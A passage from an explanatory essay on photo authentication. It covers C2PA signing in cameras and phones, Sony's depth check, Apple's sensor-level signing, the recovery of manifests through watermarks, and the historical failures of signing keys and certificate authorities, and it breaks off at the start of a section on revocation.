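Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Leica builds C2PA signing into several of its cameras. Nikon offered it too, but suspended the service in 2025 after a security flaw and hasn't restored it. In such cameras, the sensor sends its readings over an internal connection to the main processor. Software turns the readings into a picture, which the camera then signs. The Pixel 10 also signs the finished photograph.

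This order has practical advantages. The signature covers the picture people will see, after the camera has corrected colours and reduced noise. Manufacturers can also add signing to existing models through a software update, as PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* points out.

A signature can't reveal changes made to the image data before signing. Jang (2025) observes in *Signing Right Away* that the usual connection between sensor and processor neither encrypts the data nor proves where it came from. The signing program can confirm only which pixels it received, so if someone substituted other data on the way, the program would give that data a valid signature. PetaPixel, citing the magazine *Fast Company*, describes such a substitution as hard but possible.

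Google addresses part of this risk by checking that a phone is running certified software and the registered camera app. Jang proposes also protecting the connection between the sensor and the processor. In that design, the two first prove their identities to each other. The sensor then encrypts each frame and attaches a code that reveals any change, and the frames carry numbers so that nobody can insert an old one later. A protected area of the processor, separate from the operating system, develops the picture and signs an ordinary C2PA manifest.

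Much of this technology already exists for cars. The MIPI Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for connections inside devices, has published a security framework for camera links because driver-assistance systems need trustworthy camera data. The framework protects that data only as far as the processor. Jang's design extends the protection to the file that a stranger will check.

### Sony's depth check

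On 2 December 2026, Sony opened its Camera Verify service to individual photographers. It had offered its authentication system to news organisations since 2023. Sony executive Yang Cheng explained that newsrooms can vouch for their photographers, but "most photographers do not have an institution behind them" (Pageau, 2026, *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*).

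Photographers need one of ten supported Sony camera models and a signing licence that costs $24.99 a year in the United States. The camera then signs each still picture as they take it. To prove a picture's origin, they upload it to Sony, which issues a web report. The report states that a compatible Sony camera took the picture, gives the date and time, summarises any edits and identifies who issued the report. Photographers can leave out some of these details. They can link to the report in a social media post, so viewers can still find the evidence if the platform strips the manifest from the picture.

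Sony adds a check for flat subjects to the usual signature. In *Camera Authenticity Solution*, Sony acknowledges that a signature alone can't distinguish a real three-dimensional subject from a picture on a high-resolution monitor. Anyone could photograph a synthetic image on a screen, and the camera would correctly sign the result as a new photograph.

To address this, the camera stores depth information along with the picture. According to Digital Camera World, the data comes from the autofocus system, which measures distance. In a real street scene, some people and buildings are closer than others, but a screen or print showing that scene is flat. The sensor records the picture and the depth data through the same lens, so they describe the same view.

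Stout notes that the system may be unable to decide in some conditions. Distant landscapes are a likely example, because autofocus can hardly distinguish between things that are all very far away. Genuine photographs of flat subjects, such as a leaked document or a mural, should fail the depth test, and that would be no reason to suspect the photographer.

Sony added video to Camera Verify in March 2026, but so far only for news organisations. For individual photographers it covers only still images, which is a serious gap for witnesses, who often film what they see. News organisations also get a tool that locates edited areas and flags crops or brightness changes that exceed set limits.

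Viewers of a Camera Verify report must trust Sony's analysis, because the depth check runs on Sony's service. Sony also warns that its free default certificate doesn't guarantee a valid C2PA signature, and tells users who need one to obtain a certificate that meets the trust list's requirements. With the default certificate, a photographer might have a favourable report from Sony but a file that another company's validator doesn't recognise.

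### Apple's signature inside the sensor

Apple Reference Image moves the first signature into the sensor. Apple (2026) published the design on 15 September, and the feature debuted on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple criticises earlier systems for signing a picture only after the phone has processed it, because a compromised operating system could alter the picture first. Signing only the sensor's raw readings isn't enough either, because people can't view them as a photograph. Apple therefore divides the process into two stages, which it compares to taking a film negative and developing it.

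Each sensor generates its own key pair on the factory line and never releases the private key. Apple certifies the public key. When the photographer selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state where its firmware can't modify the picture data. It then signs the raw readings before they leave the hardware.

Information such as the digital zoom setting comes from elsewhere in the phone. The Secure Enclave, a protected processor that holds keys, signs this information separately, and it can't change the pixels. The signed bundle, which Apple calls a "secure digital negative", stays on the phone.

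The negative also contains evidence of when the photographer took the picture. The phone requests a signed time token from an Apple server about every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs this token together with the picture data, so the photographer must have taken the picture after Apple issued the token. After the shot, the phone requests a second token, which sets the latest possible time.

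For example, if the phone received a token at 14:05, took a picture at 14:12 and got the second token at 14:13, the picture can be dated to between 14:05 and 14:13. A phone without a connection can request the second token later, but the interval grows. If its last token is from 09:00 and it reconnects at 18:00, Apple can guarantee only that the picture was taken within those nine hours. That would still be enough for many disputes, such as whether a picture said to show this morning's attack is from last year's war.

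Apple says that earlier systems relied on a timestamp from the device's operating system, but the Pixel 10 uses a separate protected clock, and Sony attaches a time from a server.

The phone sends the negative to Private Cloud Compute only if the photographer chooses to develop it. Private Cloud Compute is Apple's system of servers that process data without letting anyone, including Apple, see it. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), based on a privacy notice in a test version of the software, lists what the phone sends: the raw image, the sensor's signatures, the time interval and the sensor's unique hardware identifiers.

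According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers next verify the signatures, confirm that the sensor and Secure Enclave belong to the same iPhone, and check that approved software is handling the image. They then turn the raw data into a JPEG. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, adds that the servers apply only the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable. This includes demosaicing, which fills in missing colours because each point on a sensor normally measures only one.

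Finally, the servers sign the JPEG with Apple's signature, which is the same on every reference image. The picture carries no public credential for the photographer or the phone, and an outsider shouldn't be able to tell whether the same device took two pictures. Google pursues the same aim on the Pixel 10 by using a different key for each photograph.

Apple's signature combines RSA-3072, a conventional algorithm, with ML-DSA-87, an algorithm designed to resist quantum computers. Using both is a sensible precaution for long-lived evidence because a forger would have to defeat both.

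The photographer ends up with a normal photograph, which they can edit freely, and a reference image. C2PA gives the reader a list of edits, but the reader must trust every program that made one. Apple lets the reader compare the edited picture with what the sensor recorded. That is easier to understand and relies on fewer companies, but the photographer must be willing to share the unedited scene. Someone who blurred a witness's face would reveal it by publishing the reference image. Sony's service can summarise the edits without showing the original.

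Apple's design also requires a great deal of trust in Apple. Once Apple's servers have developed the negative, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the photographer restores it. After the negative is erased, the remaining evidence is Apple's statement that its servers checked the sensor's signature. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers also objected that the anonymity guarantee depends on Apple's cloud. Apple can revoke fraudulent images, and says it can do so without revealing who took them.

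Gregory nevertheless considers it the most reliable approach to capture so far. I think the published design supports that judgement for the path from the sensor to the finished picture, where it removes several opportunities for tampering that Jang and Apple both describe. Few witnesses will have it soon, though. It needs a new, expensive phone and works only if the photographer has chosen the mode beforehand. At launch, Apple isn't offering it in China, and iPhone 18 Pro owners in the European Union can develop and view reference images but can't take them, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026).

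Researchers at ETH Zurich have built a sensor chip on a similar principle. It signs images, video and sound as it captures them. The signature can go into a public register that nobody can alter, such as a blockchain, and anyone with the original data can check it against the signature. PetaPixel quotes one of the developers, Fernando Cardes, who says that a forger would have to attack the chip physically, which would make mass production of signed fakes "practically impossible".

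The ETH design requires less trust in a single company than Apple's, because people can check the chip's signature themselves. It also covers video. But the signature matches the original sensor data, while newspapers publish processed pictures. Someone still has to show that the processing didn't falsify the picture, a job Apple gives to its servers. Manufacturers would also have to redesign their sensors, and Cardes and colleagues are still exploring how to reduce the cost.

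### Photographs of screens and staged scenes

Moving the signature into the sensor doesn't solve the problem of photographed screens, because a sensor records and signs light from a monitor as accurately as light from a street. Felix Franke, who developed the ETH chip with Cardes, says that with their method it barely matters whether the people and technology that process and transmit the data are trustworthy, but it still matters whether the person who points the camera is.

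Photographing a screen requires no stolen key and no change to the camera, so without some defence the share of fakes with a valid signature could be well above the one in 1,000 used in the earlier arithmetic.

Sony is the only one of these manufacturers to have published a method aimed directly at detecting photographs of screens. Developers raised the same objection to Apple Reference Image soon after Apple published the design, according to InfoQ. Apple also runs a fraud check, in which an AI model scores whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors. A photograph of a screen would presumably have those characteristics, since a genuine sensor took it. Gregory notes that Apple's design document doesn't specify whether the check also looks for screens, although specialised capture apps have done so for some time. Apple keeps the model's workings private to make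 it harder to attack. Gregory finds this defensible, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the model would handle photographs of screens.

Google and Leica follow the C2PA standard, which covers only how a device or program made the file. This is an honest position, but a viewer who sees that a camera took the picture may easily assume that more has been verified.

A staged scene is even harder to detect, because it has real depth. Actors can play victims, and a photographer can move objects before taking the picture. Sony says Camera Verify doesn't establish whether what a photo "is claimed to show is true", and iClarified says Apple's system can't determine whether someone staged the scene. The misleading Rafah video would have passed Sony's depth check too, because the cheering crowd was really there.

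## The case for combining methods

Platforms often discard manifests. Watermarks usually survive an upload, but they hold very little information and can be forged. Young and colleagues therefore conclude that no single method is enough. They recommend signing a manifest, keeping a copy of it online, and using a hidden watermark to link the picture to that copy.

Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has a stake in that conclusion. But its experts spent several months of 2025 looking for ways these methods fail, and much of their study describes failures.

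In this scheme, a photographer's editing program can add a watermark to a genuine photograph to identify the manifest, so a watermark doesn't necessarily mean that AI made the picture.

### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA defines two ways to tie a manifest to a picture. A hard binding is a hash of the file, which matches only that exact file. A soft binding is a watermark or a fingerprint, and it can also match a copy that someone has resized or compressed. A fingerprint here is a code computed from a simplified version of the picture, so copies with small changes get the same code or a similar one.

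Suppose a photojournalist expects platforms to strip her manifest. The recovery process that C2PA describes would work like this:

1. Her editing program adds a watermark containing an identifier. It does so before signing, because the watermark changes the pixels and therefore the hash.
2. The program signs the manifest, attaches it to the picture and puts a copy in an online repository, such as one run by a group of news organisations.
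3. She posts the picture, and the platform discards the attached manifest.
4. A reader's browser finds the watermark and reads the identifier. A lookup service tells it which repository holds the manifest, and the browser downloads it.
5. The validator checks the manifest's signature and compares the hash in the manifest with that of the reader's file.

If the hashes match, the reader has the same evidence as if the platform had kept the manifest. Removing the manifest does not necessarily prevent a match, because the hash never covered it.

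However, C2PA notes that platforms often change a picture's resolution or quality as well as removing the manifest, which alters the file even when viewers see no difference. The watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the validator can no longer prove that this is the file the photojournalist signed. It can still compare a fingerprint stored in the manifest with one computed from the reader's file, which helps to catch a watermark copied from another picture. A match is only evidence that the pictures are similar, and C2PA's standard doesn't let a soft binding like this replace a hard one.

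### Sixty possible results

To compare the methods, Young and colleagues imagined a file that a secure cloud service had created, signed, watermarked and fingerprinted, with databases linking the three. They then worked out what a validator might find after various attacks and errors. The attached manifest could match, fail to match or be missing. The watermark and the fingerprint each had five possible results, including no response from the database. They assigned a level of confidence to each of the 60 combinations.

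| Confidence | Combinations | What the validator finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 20 | The file exactly matches its attached manifest (16) or one found through the watermark (4) |
| Low | 10 | The watermark leads to a stored manifest, but the file doesn't match it |
| Lowest | 18 | The watermark leads to no manifest, but the fingerprint matches a database entry |
| Cannot be asserted | 12 | Neither the watermark nor the fingerprint leads anywhere |

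These ratings come from reasoning about possible cases, and the counts don't show how often each case occurs. Young and colleagues expect most files to produce no usable result until C2PA is more common.

The watermark accounts for only four of the 20 high ratings. In two of them, the manifest is missing. In the other two, the file's manifest doesn't match the file, perhaps because someone replaced the original manifest, and the watermark leads to the matching one. All four require an exact hash match. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* presents recovery by watermark as a way to validate a broader volume of media with high confidence. The size of the increase depends on how often platforms remove a manifest without otherwise changing the file, which the study didn't measure.

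The clear advantage of fingerprints is that they add nothing to the picture, so there is nothing to strip out. But two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, and attackers can create such matches deliberately. A small edit can also change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. Someone therefore has to compare the pictures by eye. This means storing at least a thumbnail of each original along with its fingerprint, and storage costs rise quickly for video. Young and colleagues recommend fingerprints for forensic investigators who have time to make these comparisons.

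One of their ratings seems too low. If a fingerprint leads to a stored manifest and the file exactly matches the hash in it, they still assign the lowest confidence level and ask for human review. But an exact match is equally good evidence however the validator found the manifest.

### Why offline cameras rank lower

The high ratings are based on signing in a data centre, where professional administrators protect the programs and keys. A camera or laptop is controlled by its owner, who may have a reason to cheat. Protected storage can stop the owner from copying the key, but often does little to stop an unauthorised program from using it. Such a program could put a valid signature on false statements. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device can't support high-confidence results.

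They think phones can largely overcome this, because Android and iOS can confirm that an approved program is running unmodified. The Pixel 10 relies on such checks. Personal computers are harder to secure because their owners can change almost any program on them. Since version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, a certificate can indicate how secure the signing environment was, but as of January 2026 there was no guidance on how to show this to viewers.

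Under this ranking, an AI-generated picture from a well-run cloud service can have more dependable provenance than a photograph a witness took with an ordinary camera. People in dangerous places often can't use an online signing service, or would be unwise to. Young and colleagues recognise this and want secure offline devices to become widely available.

### Making a genuine picture look synthetic

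A reversal attack can use a trivial AI edit instead of a false watermark. Jessica Young, who co-chaired the study, gives an example in Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*. In a real photograph of a sports event, 80% of the crowd supports the home team. A supporter of the away team wants people to believe the crowd is fake, so they use an AI tool to slightly change one person in a corner. Validators may then report the picture as AI-generated, although the crowd was real.

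This attack needs no false statement or broken signature. The AI tool correctly records that it changed the picture, but a validator that reduces the record to an "AI" label misleads the viewer. Young and colleagues suggest that validators also show a thumbnail of the original and mark the edited area, so that viewers can see how little changed. This would probably help people who open the details, but people scrolling through a feed may see only the label. Young and colleagues did not test the display on viewers.

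In the opposite attack, someone attaches a signed statement to a synthetic picture, claiming that a camera took it. A validator that checks for reports of stolen keys can reject the statement if someone has reported the theft of the signer's key. Otherwise, it may display the false statement as reliable.

### When the watermark and the manifest disagree

Two systems can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a picture's manifest describes it as edited by a person but its watermark identifies it as AI-generated.

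Researchers generated 500 images with the open model Stable Diffusion XL and added a 256-bit watermark from Meta. They then made two signed versions of each image. One version's manifest disclosed the AI model, while the other's mentioned only a photo editor. When they submitted an image to the public Content Credentials Verify site, the site described it as AI-generated or human-edited based on the manifest and did not check the watermark.

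Nemecek and colleagues propose checking the manifest and the watermark together. If the software finds an AI watermark in a file whose valid manifest doesn't disclose AI, it reports an "authenticated fake". They counted a watermark as present if at least 75% of its 256 bits were correct. That threshold of 192 bits is eight standard deviations above the 128 matches expected by chance, using the same arithmetic as for text watermarks.

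The rule classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with contradictory signals. Of those, 1,500 had gone through compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot before signing, and every one still had at least 90% of its watermark bits correct. The perfect score mostly shows that this watermark survived ordinary handling. The tests covered one watermark and no genuine photographs. The researchers signed the manifests with a certificate they made themselves, and the Verify site warned that it didn't recognise the issuer. They expect a trusted certificate to remove the warning, but did not test one.

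C2PA's rules only partly prevent such contradictions. Its guidance requires a program that creates content to state the type of source, such as a generative model. But an editing program that opens an unlabelled AI picture did not create it, and may have no information about its origin. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require programs to check for watermarks before signing. That would help, but the programs would need access to many companies' detectors, which the companies restrict to protect their watermarks.

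The label "authenticated fake" is also accurate only if the watermark is right. If someone added a false AI watermark to a genuine photograph with a valid manifest, the rule would label the photograph a fake. The rule can detect a contradiction, but not which signal is wrong. It also detects nothing if the watermark has disappeared and only the misleading manifest remains, a case Nemecek and colleagues consider arguably more dangerous.

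C2PA leaves the decision to people. In one of its examples, a citizen journalist films civil unrest and stores the signed manifest in a repository. Years later, someone replaces the manifest attached to the video and presents the footage as recent. A news producer uses a watermark or fingerprint to find the original manifest, checks by eye that it belongs to the same video, and sees that its time-stamp is earlier. The producer now has good reason to reject the claim that the footage is recent. Dates help less when the dispute is whether AI made the picture, because an AI-generated picture can also have an early time-stamp.

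The procedure that Young and colleagues recommend could miss the contradiction, because their validator doesn't need to check the watermark once an attached manifest is valid and matches the file. If a trusted signer had signed the misleading manifests in the experiment, those images would have received a high-confidence result. This fits their definition of "high confidence", which is that the file and the signer's statements are unchanged. Young and colleagues vouch for the accuracy of the statements only when a trusted service, such as Microsoft's own, both creates and signs the media.

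### Showing the public only the strongest results

Young and colleagues advise providers of validation tools to consider showing the public only high-confidence results, while letting forensic investigators see weaker ones too. If a tool does show weaker results publicly, they want it to mark them clearly as such. They hope to keep people from trusting doubtful matches and to give attackers fewer misleading results to exploit.

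The drawback of this advice is that the public would see no result for most files. If the Minab photograph had carried a manifest and a watermark, and a platform had compressed it, a validator might still have found the stored manifest. But the hashes would not have matched, so the public would not have seen that result. Ordinary viewers could not have distinguished the picture from an unsigned one, though a journalist with access to the weaker result could have compared it with the original.

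C2PA is more willing to show recovered manifests. In another of its examples, a browser reads the watermark in a screenshot of an AI-generated picture, retrieves the manifest and shows the viewer that AI made the image. A screenshot can't match the original hash, so Young and colleagues would rate that result low. Their caution makes sense for labels that appear automatically beside millions of posts, but it is harder to defend when someone is checking a particular disputed picture. They allow that some tools may need to give selected users every available signal.

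Young and colleagues also expect their advice to need revision. Once signing is common enough to make viewers suspicious of unsigned files, validators may want to tell viewers when they can't establish a file's provenance. Young and colleagues say this could matter for footage of human rights abuses, because the people filming may have no signing tools and investigators may need other evidence.

Some security researchers think even a high-confidence result is less reliable than the term suggests. They argue that C2PA's current specifications fail to meet their own security goals, and that nobody should yet rely on them for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Recovering a manifest by watermark doesn't answer this objection, because it only restores the same manifest.

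## Can signing keys and devices be kept secure?

As the earlier arithmetic showed, a signature is good evidence only if forgers can rarely get one.

Supporters expect hardware to keep forgery rare. Starling Lab relies on secure enclaves to hold a camera's private keys. Google (2025) says certificate authorities have an incentive to certify only genuine apps from trusted developers, because bad actors would otherwise undermine the system. C2PA says its model of authorities and trust lists has been used for decades and has "proven to be effective".

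Critics argue that one compromised device can sign any number of fakes. They also consider a signed fake worse than one that a detector misses, because the signature gives people a reason to believe the picture.

### The DigiNotar breach

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. Browsers worldwide accepted its certificates, and the Dutch government used them for its online services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the official investigation by the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs how an intruder took over DigiNotar.

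The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and moved from there into the office network. The company kept the servers that issued certificates in a separate part of its network, with no direct connection to the internet. The intruder reached them on 1 July through other compromised machines, issued the first false certificate on 10 July, and eventually controlled all eight certificate servers.

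Investigators found 531 false certificates and warned that there might be more. The names on them included the CIA, MI6 and the anonymity network Tor (Schwartz, 2011, *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor*). DigiNotar had made the intruder's work easier by using weak passwords, unpatched software and servers without antivirus protection, according to SC Magazine's summary of Fox-IT's interim report.

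DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys on request and is built not to release them. The intruder didn't need to extract them, because staff activated keys with smartcards, and while a key was active, anyone who controlled the server could have the module sign a certificate.

DigiNotar discovered the breach on 19 July, when it repaired a daily automated check that had stopped working. The check found certificates that didn't match the office records. The company revoked the false ones it could find, hired a security firm and believed by the end of July that the incident was over. It had missed a certificate that covered google.com addresses.

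Someone used that certificate for weeks to impersonate Google to people in Iran. Users who tried to reach Google's sites arrived at fraudulent copies, where the attacker could collect their passwords. On 28 August a Gmail user posted on a Google support forum about a warning from the Chrome browser, which had blocked the page because of an extra check it ran on Google's own certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

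Many browsers had checked with DigiNotar's server whether the Google certificate was still valid, and the server had logged the requests. They came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The address count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never sent such requests.

On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that still trusted the company then did the same. A court in Haarlem declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

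Hoogstraaten and colleagues could never establish everything the intruder had done, because DigiNotar had stored its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and they found signs of tampering. Suspicious log entries could suggest what had happened, but their absence didn't show that nothing had happened. The intruder might also have issued certificates that looked identical to genuine ones except for the key. Nobody could therefore rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, including those of honest customers.

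### The weakest authority on the list

Google had no part in issuing the certificate that the attacker used against its customers. Under the web's standard check, a browser accepted a certificate for any domain name from any authority on its trust list. A site's security therefore depended on the worst-run authority on the list, even if the site's owner had never dealt with it.

The risk grows with the length of the list. If each of n authorities has a probability p of a serious breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent, then

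chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each authority had a 0.5% chance of being breached each year (an invented figure) and breaches were independent, a list of 10 authorities would have about a 5% chance of at least one breach each year, and a list of 100 would have about a 39% chance. Real breaches may not be independent, since someone who has broken into one authority can try the same method on others. The intruder at DigiNotar left a signature that had also been found after a breach at another certificate company, Comodo, in March 2011.

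The web has since added public logs that make false certificates harder to hide, but DigiNotar's history still weakens Google's argument about incentives. DigiNotar had a strong commercial reason to issue certificates carefully, because its business depended on browsers trusting it, but its security was poor. An authority on C2PA's list could fail the same way, and an intruder could then obtain certificates that made a forger's software look like a respected camera.

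Apple avoids this weakness because no outside authority can vouch for a reference image, but security then depends entirely on how well Apple protects its own systems.

### Copied keys

A thief with a stolen private key can sign as its owner without deceiving any authority. Software companies sign their programs so that an operating system can check who made them. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and came to light in 2010, contained components with valid signatures from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, though neither had made the components. The attackers had signed them with the companies' private keys, and how they got the keys has never become public. Windows accepted the components because the signatures were mathematically correct.

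Camera makers had a similar experience long before C2PA. Canon sold a system that let users, including the Associated Press, check whether anyone had retouched a photograph or changed its recorded time or location. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) certified a version for one professional camera in August 2007, after an independent laboratory evaluated it.

In November 2010 Dmitry Sklyarov, an analyst at the Russian company ElcomSoft, showed that he could forge Canon's verification data. Computerworld reported that he had extracted the secret keys of ten camera models. In the second version of the system, all cameras of the same model shared one key, so opening up one camera was enough to forge pictures from all the others. ElcomSoft published a picture of an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the moon, and Canon's checking software accepted it as unaltered.

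Canon was slow to respond. ElcomSoft had tried several times to contact it about three months earlier, and a senior manager in Canon's technical department eventually confirmed receiving the report. In *Alteration of image originality verification data*, an undated notice to customers, Canon concedes that the system could wrongly verify retouched images as authentic. The notice gives contact details for customer support but offers no repair. Photography Bay (2011) mentions a similar request from Canon Europe that April. IPA revoked the system's certification on 1 July 2011.

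Nikon's system failed the same way. On 28 April 2011, ElcomSoft (2011) announced that it had extracted the signing key from a Nikon camera and produced forged pictures that passed Nikon's own check. It listed nine affected models and said that Nikon's branches in the United States, Europe and Japan had not replied. That July, The Digital Picture's *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory* (2011) reprinted a Nikon USA advisory that acknowledged reports of a vulnerability but offered no fix.

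ElcomSoft sells forensic and password-recovery software, so it profits from this kind of publicity. But its evidence was easy to test, because it posted the forged pictures online and customers could check them with the manufacturers' own software.

The breaks also harmed photographers who had never forged anything. According to ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010), the flaw cast doubt on every Canon-signed photograph already used as evidence. A spokeswoman for Britain's Crown Prosecution Service told Computerworld that if defence lawyers raised such doubts, the court would hear legal argument and decide.

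Sklyarov recommended that Canon's future cameras do the calculation in a cryptographic processor that doesn't expose the key, and that Canon stop them from running anyone else's code. Manufacturers have made good progress on the first recommendation. The Pixel 10, for example, generates its keys inside a security chip. Keeping other people's code off the device has turned out to be much harder.

### Three ways to get a false signature

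In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) got a phone camera app with C2PA's highest security rating to sign a synthetic image as a genuine photograph. The private key stayed in the phone's security chip throughout. A year earlier, another researcher used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image.

Neither Google nor C2PA seems to have published a formal reply to Buchanan. He reports that Google apparently removed the "captured with a camera" label from a video he had posted on YouTube as a demonstration. Removing that label doesn't address fakes whose makers don't disclose them.

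The failures described so far are of three kinds, and secure hardware helps much more with some than with others:

| Failure | Examples | Does secure hardware help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone copies a private key | Canon, Nikon | Yes, this is its main purpose |
| Someone makes a device misuse a key that it still holds | Buchanan's demonstration, DigiNotar's security module | Only if it also controls what the key can sign |
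| An authority issues a certificate wrongly | DigiNotar | Not in the camera. At the authority, it prevents copying but not misuse |

Copying a key is the worst of these for a camera maker. A forger with a copied key can sign pictures on any computer and pass the key on to others, and if many cameras share the key, all of them lose credibility. Secure chips have made copying much harder than it was with the systems of 2010. A forger who can only misuse a device has to keep control of it, but can still sign a great many pictures. A forger with a wrongly issued certificate can use a new key and needs no camera.

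Apple signs pictures in the sensor to try to stop someone who has taken over the phone's operating system from getting a synthetic picture signed. Before Apple published the design, Buchanan expected the company's control over both hardware and software to give it a significant advantage. He thought the easiest attacks might then become optical ones, such as photographing a screen.

Some files can be altered without any of these failures. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that someone could replace a file's trusted time-stamp, or change the location in a picture from a Pixel 10 Pro, and the validators they tried did not detect it. The signature was still valid because it didn't cover those parts of the file. Better rules can fix this without new hardware. The researchers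 say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### How costly forgery has to be

Supporters can accept all of this and still defend signing. Locks are useful although burglars can pick them, and a signature may be useful if forging one costs more than most forgers are willing to pay. Whether it does depends on how many fakes one success will produce:

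cost per fake = cost of compromising a device / number of fakes it signs before someone stops it

Suppose compromising a device costs $50,000. If the manufacturer notices after 10 fakes, each has cost the forger $5,000. If the device signs 100,000 fakes before the manufacturer notices, each has cost 50 cents. So critics can be right that one compromised device is enough to sign any number of fakes, but forgery can still be expensive, as supporters claim, if someone notices the compromise quickly.

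Privacy protections make a compromised phone or key harder to notice. The unlinkable certificates that Lynch and Hanna describe for the Pixel 10 protect witnesses, but they also prevent outsiders from telling whether 1,000 signed pictures came from 1,000 phones or from one. Apple has tried to protect privacy while still detecting misuse. Its public signature doesn't identify the phone, but Gregory reports that Apple's fraud analysis keeps a running score for each sensor. If a series of pictures departs far enough from what the sensor should physically produce, Apple can revoke them all.

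For everyday disputes, signatures probably need to be only moderately expensive to forge. An insurer that asks for signed photographs of a damaged car doesn't need a signature that a government couldn't forge. Few people would spend $5,000 on a forgery to support a false claim for $2,000, though more might cheat if someone with a compromised phone sold signatures cheaply. A newsroom could also use forgeable signatures to decide which incoming pictures to examine first, since its editors would still investigate the important ones.

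Cost is a much weaker protection when a single picture can affect a war or an election, because the forger needs only one success and $50,000 is trivial for a state. Buchanan argues that governments and phone-forensics companies already stockpile undisclosed security flaws, and that these are the groups people would least want to be able to forge signatures.

A valid signature on the Minab photograph would have answered someone who casually called it AI-generated, because an ordinary person would have struggled to forge one. It would have been less persuasive to someone who believed that the Iranian government had fabricated the picture, since a government might have the means to forge the signature too. The signature would have been harder to dismiss if the photographer could have shown it to independent journalists, along with the phone and other pictures from the same funeral.

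Neither side has the figures to settle the question. Buchanan considers some attacks on phones cheap, and the developers of the ETH sensor expect mass forgery to be practically impossible, but they are judging different devices. A fair comparison would need independent teams to attack each certified product and publish what a false signature cost them, how many they could produce before the manufacturer noticed, and whether an update stopped the attack.

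According to Golaszewski and colleagues, C2PA's conformance programme certifies products without technical review, largely on the basis of what the makers report about themselves. They want independent security audits. Canon's experience suggests that these audits would have to be demanding, because its system had passed an independent evaluation at EAL2, the second-lowest of seven levels in the international scheme.

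Sensor-level signing needs such tests most, because the case for it still relies mainly on its designers' descriptions. If skilled teams with physical access to the phones tried for several years and failed to make Apple's sensors sign false data, that would be strong evidence for the supporters' position. A cheap attack that worked on one phone after another would show that the critics' objection applies to the sensor as well.

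## Can trust be withdrawn after a compromise?

How many fakes a forger can pass off with a compromised camera depends on how soon others stop accepting its signatures. The manufacturer first has to notice the compromise and revoke the camera's certificate, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. Then the software that checks pictures has to receive notice of the revocation. Each of these steps has failed with website certificates.

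### How browsers find out

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list, or CRL. A certificate authority publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked. The browser downloads the list, checks it for the website's certificate, and reuses it until it expires. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the median certificate's list was 51 KB. The largest lists reached 76 MB, a lot to download before opening one page.

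The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets the browser query the authority about a single certificate. The authority's server returns a signed status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This takes much less data, but the visitor has to wait for the response, and the authority can see which sites people visit.

Browser makers also had to decide what a browser should do when it gets no response. If it refuses to open the page, a fault at the authority makes every site it has certified unreachable. Most browsers therefore treat the certificate as good, which engineers call soft-fail. This disables the check when people need it most. An attacker who can redirect people to a false copy of a site, as someone did to Google's users in Iran after the DigiNotar breach, can probably block the query too.

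In a variant called stapling, the website fetches the signed response and sends it with its certificate. This is quicker and more private, but an impostor can leave the response out. Engineers then proposed certificates that would be valid only with a stapled response. Helme recalls in *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025* that this was unpopular, because a site's availability would have depended on a server that its owner didn't control.

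A browser maker can instead collect revocations from the authorities and send them to browsers in advance. An attacker then has no query to block, and checking a certificate doesn't reveal which sites a person visits. But the full list is large, so Google included only a small part of it in Chrome. Liu and colleagues found that Chrome's list held only 0.35% of revoked certificates. They suggested compressing the list with Bloom filters, which Mozilla later did for Firefox with CRLite.

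A Bloom filter is a compact table that never misses a certificate on the list of revoked ones but sometimes wrongly reports one that isn't on it. CRLite corrects these errors before the data reaches the browser. Public logs record nearly every certificate in use on the web, so Mozilla can run all the unrevoked ones through the filter and put those it wrongly reports into a second, smaller filter. A third filter corrects the second's few errors, and so on until none remain. Firefox can then look up any of these certificates on the user's own device.

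Short-lived certificates make revocation less necessary. If a thief steals a key at a random moment in a certificate's life, the certificate remains usable for half its lifetime on average. That is 199 days for a 398-day certificate, but 23.5 days for a 47-day one.

### Heartbleed and the 2015 measurements

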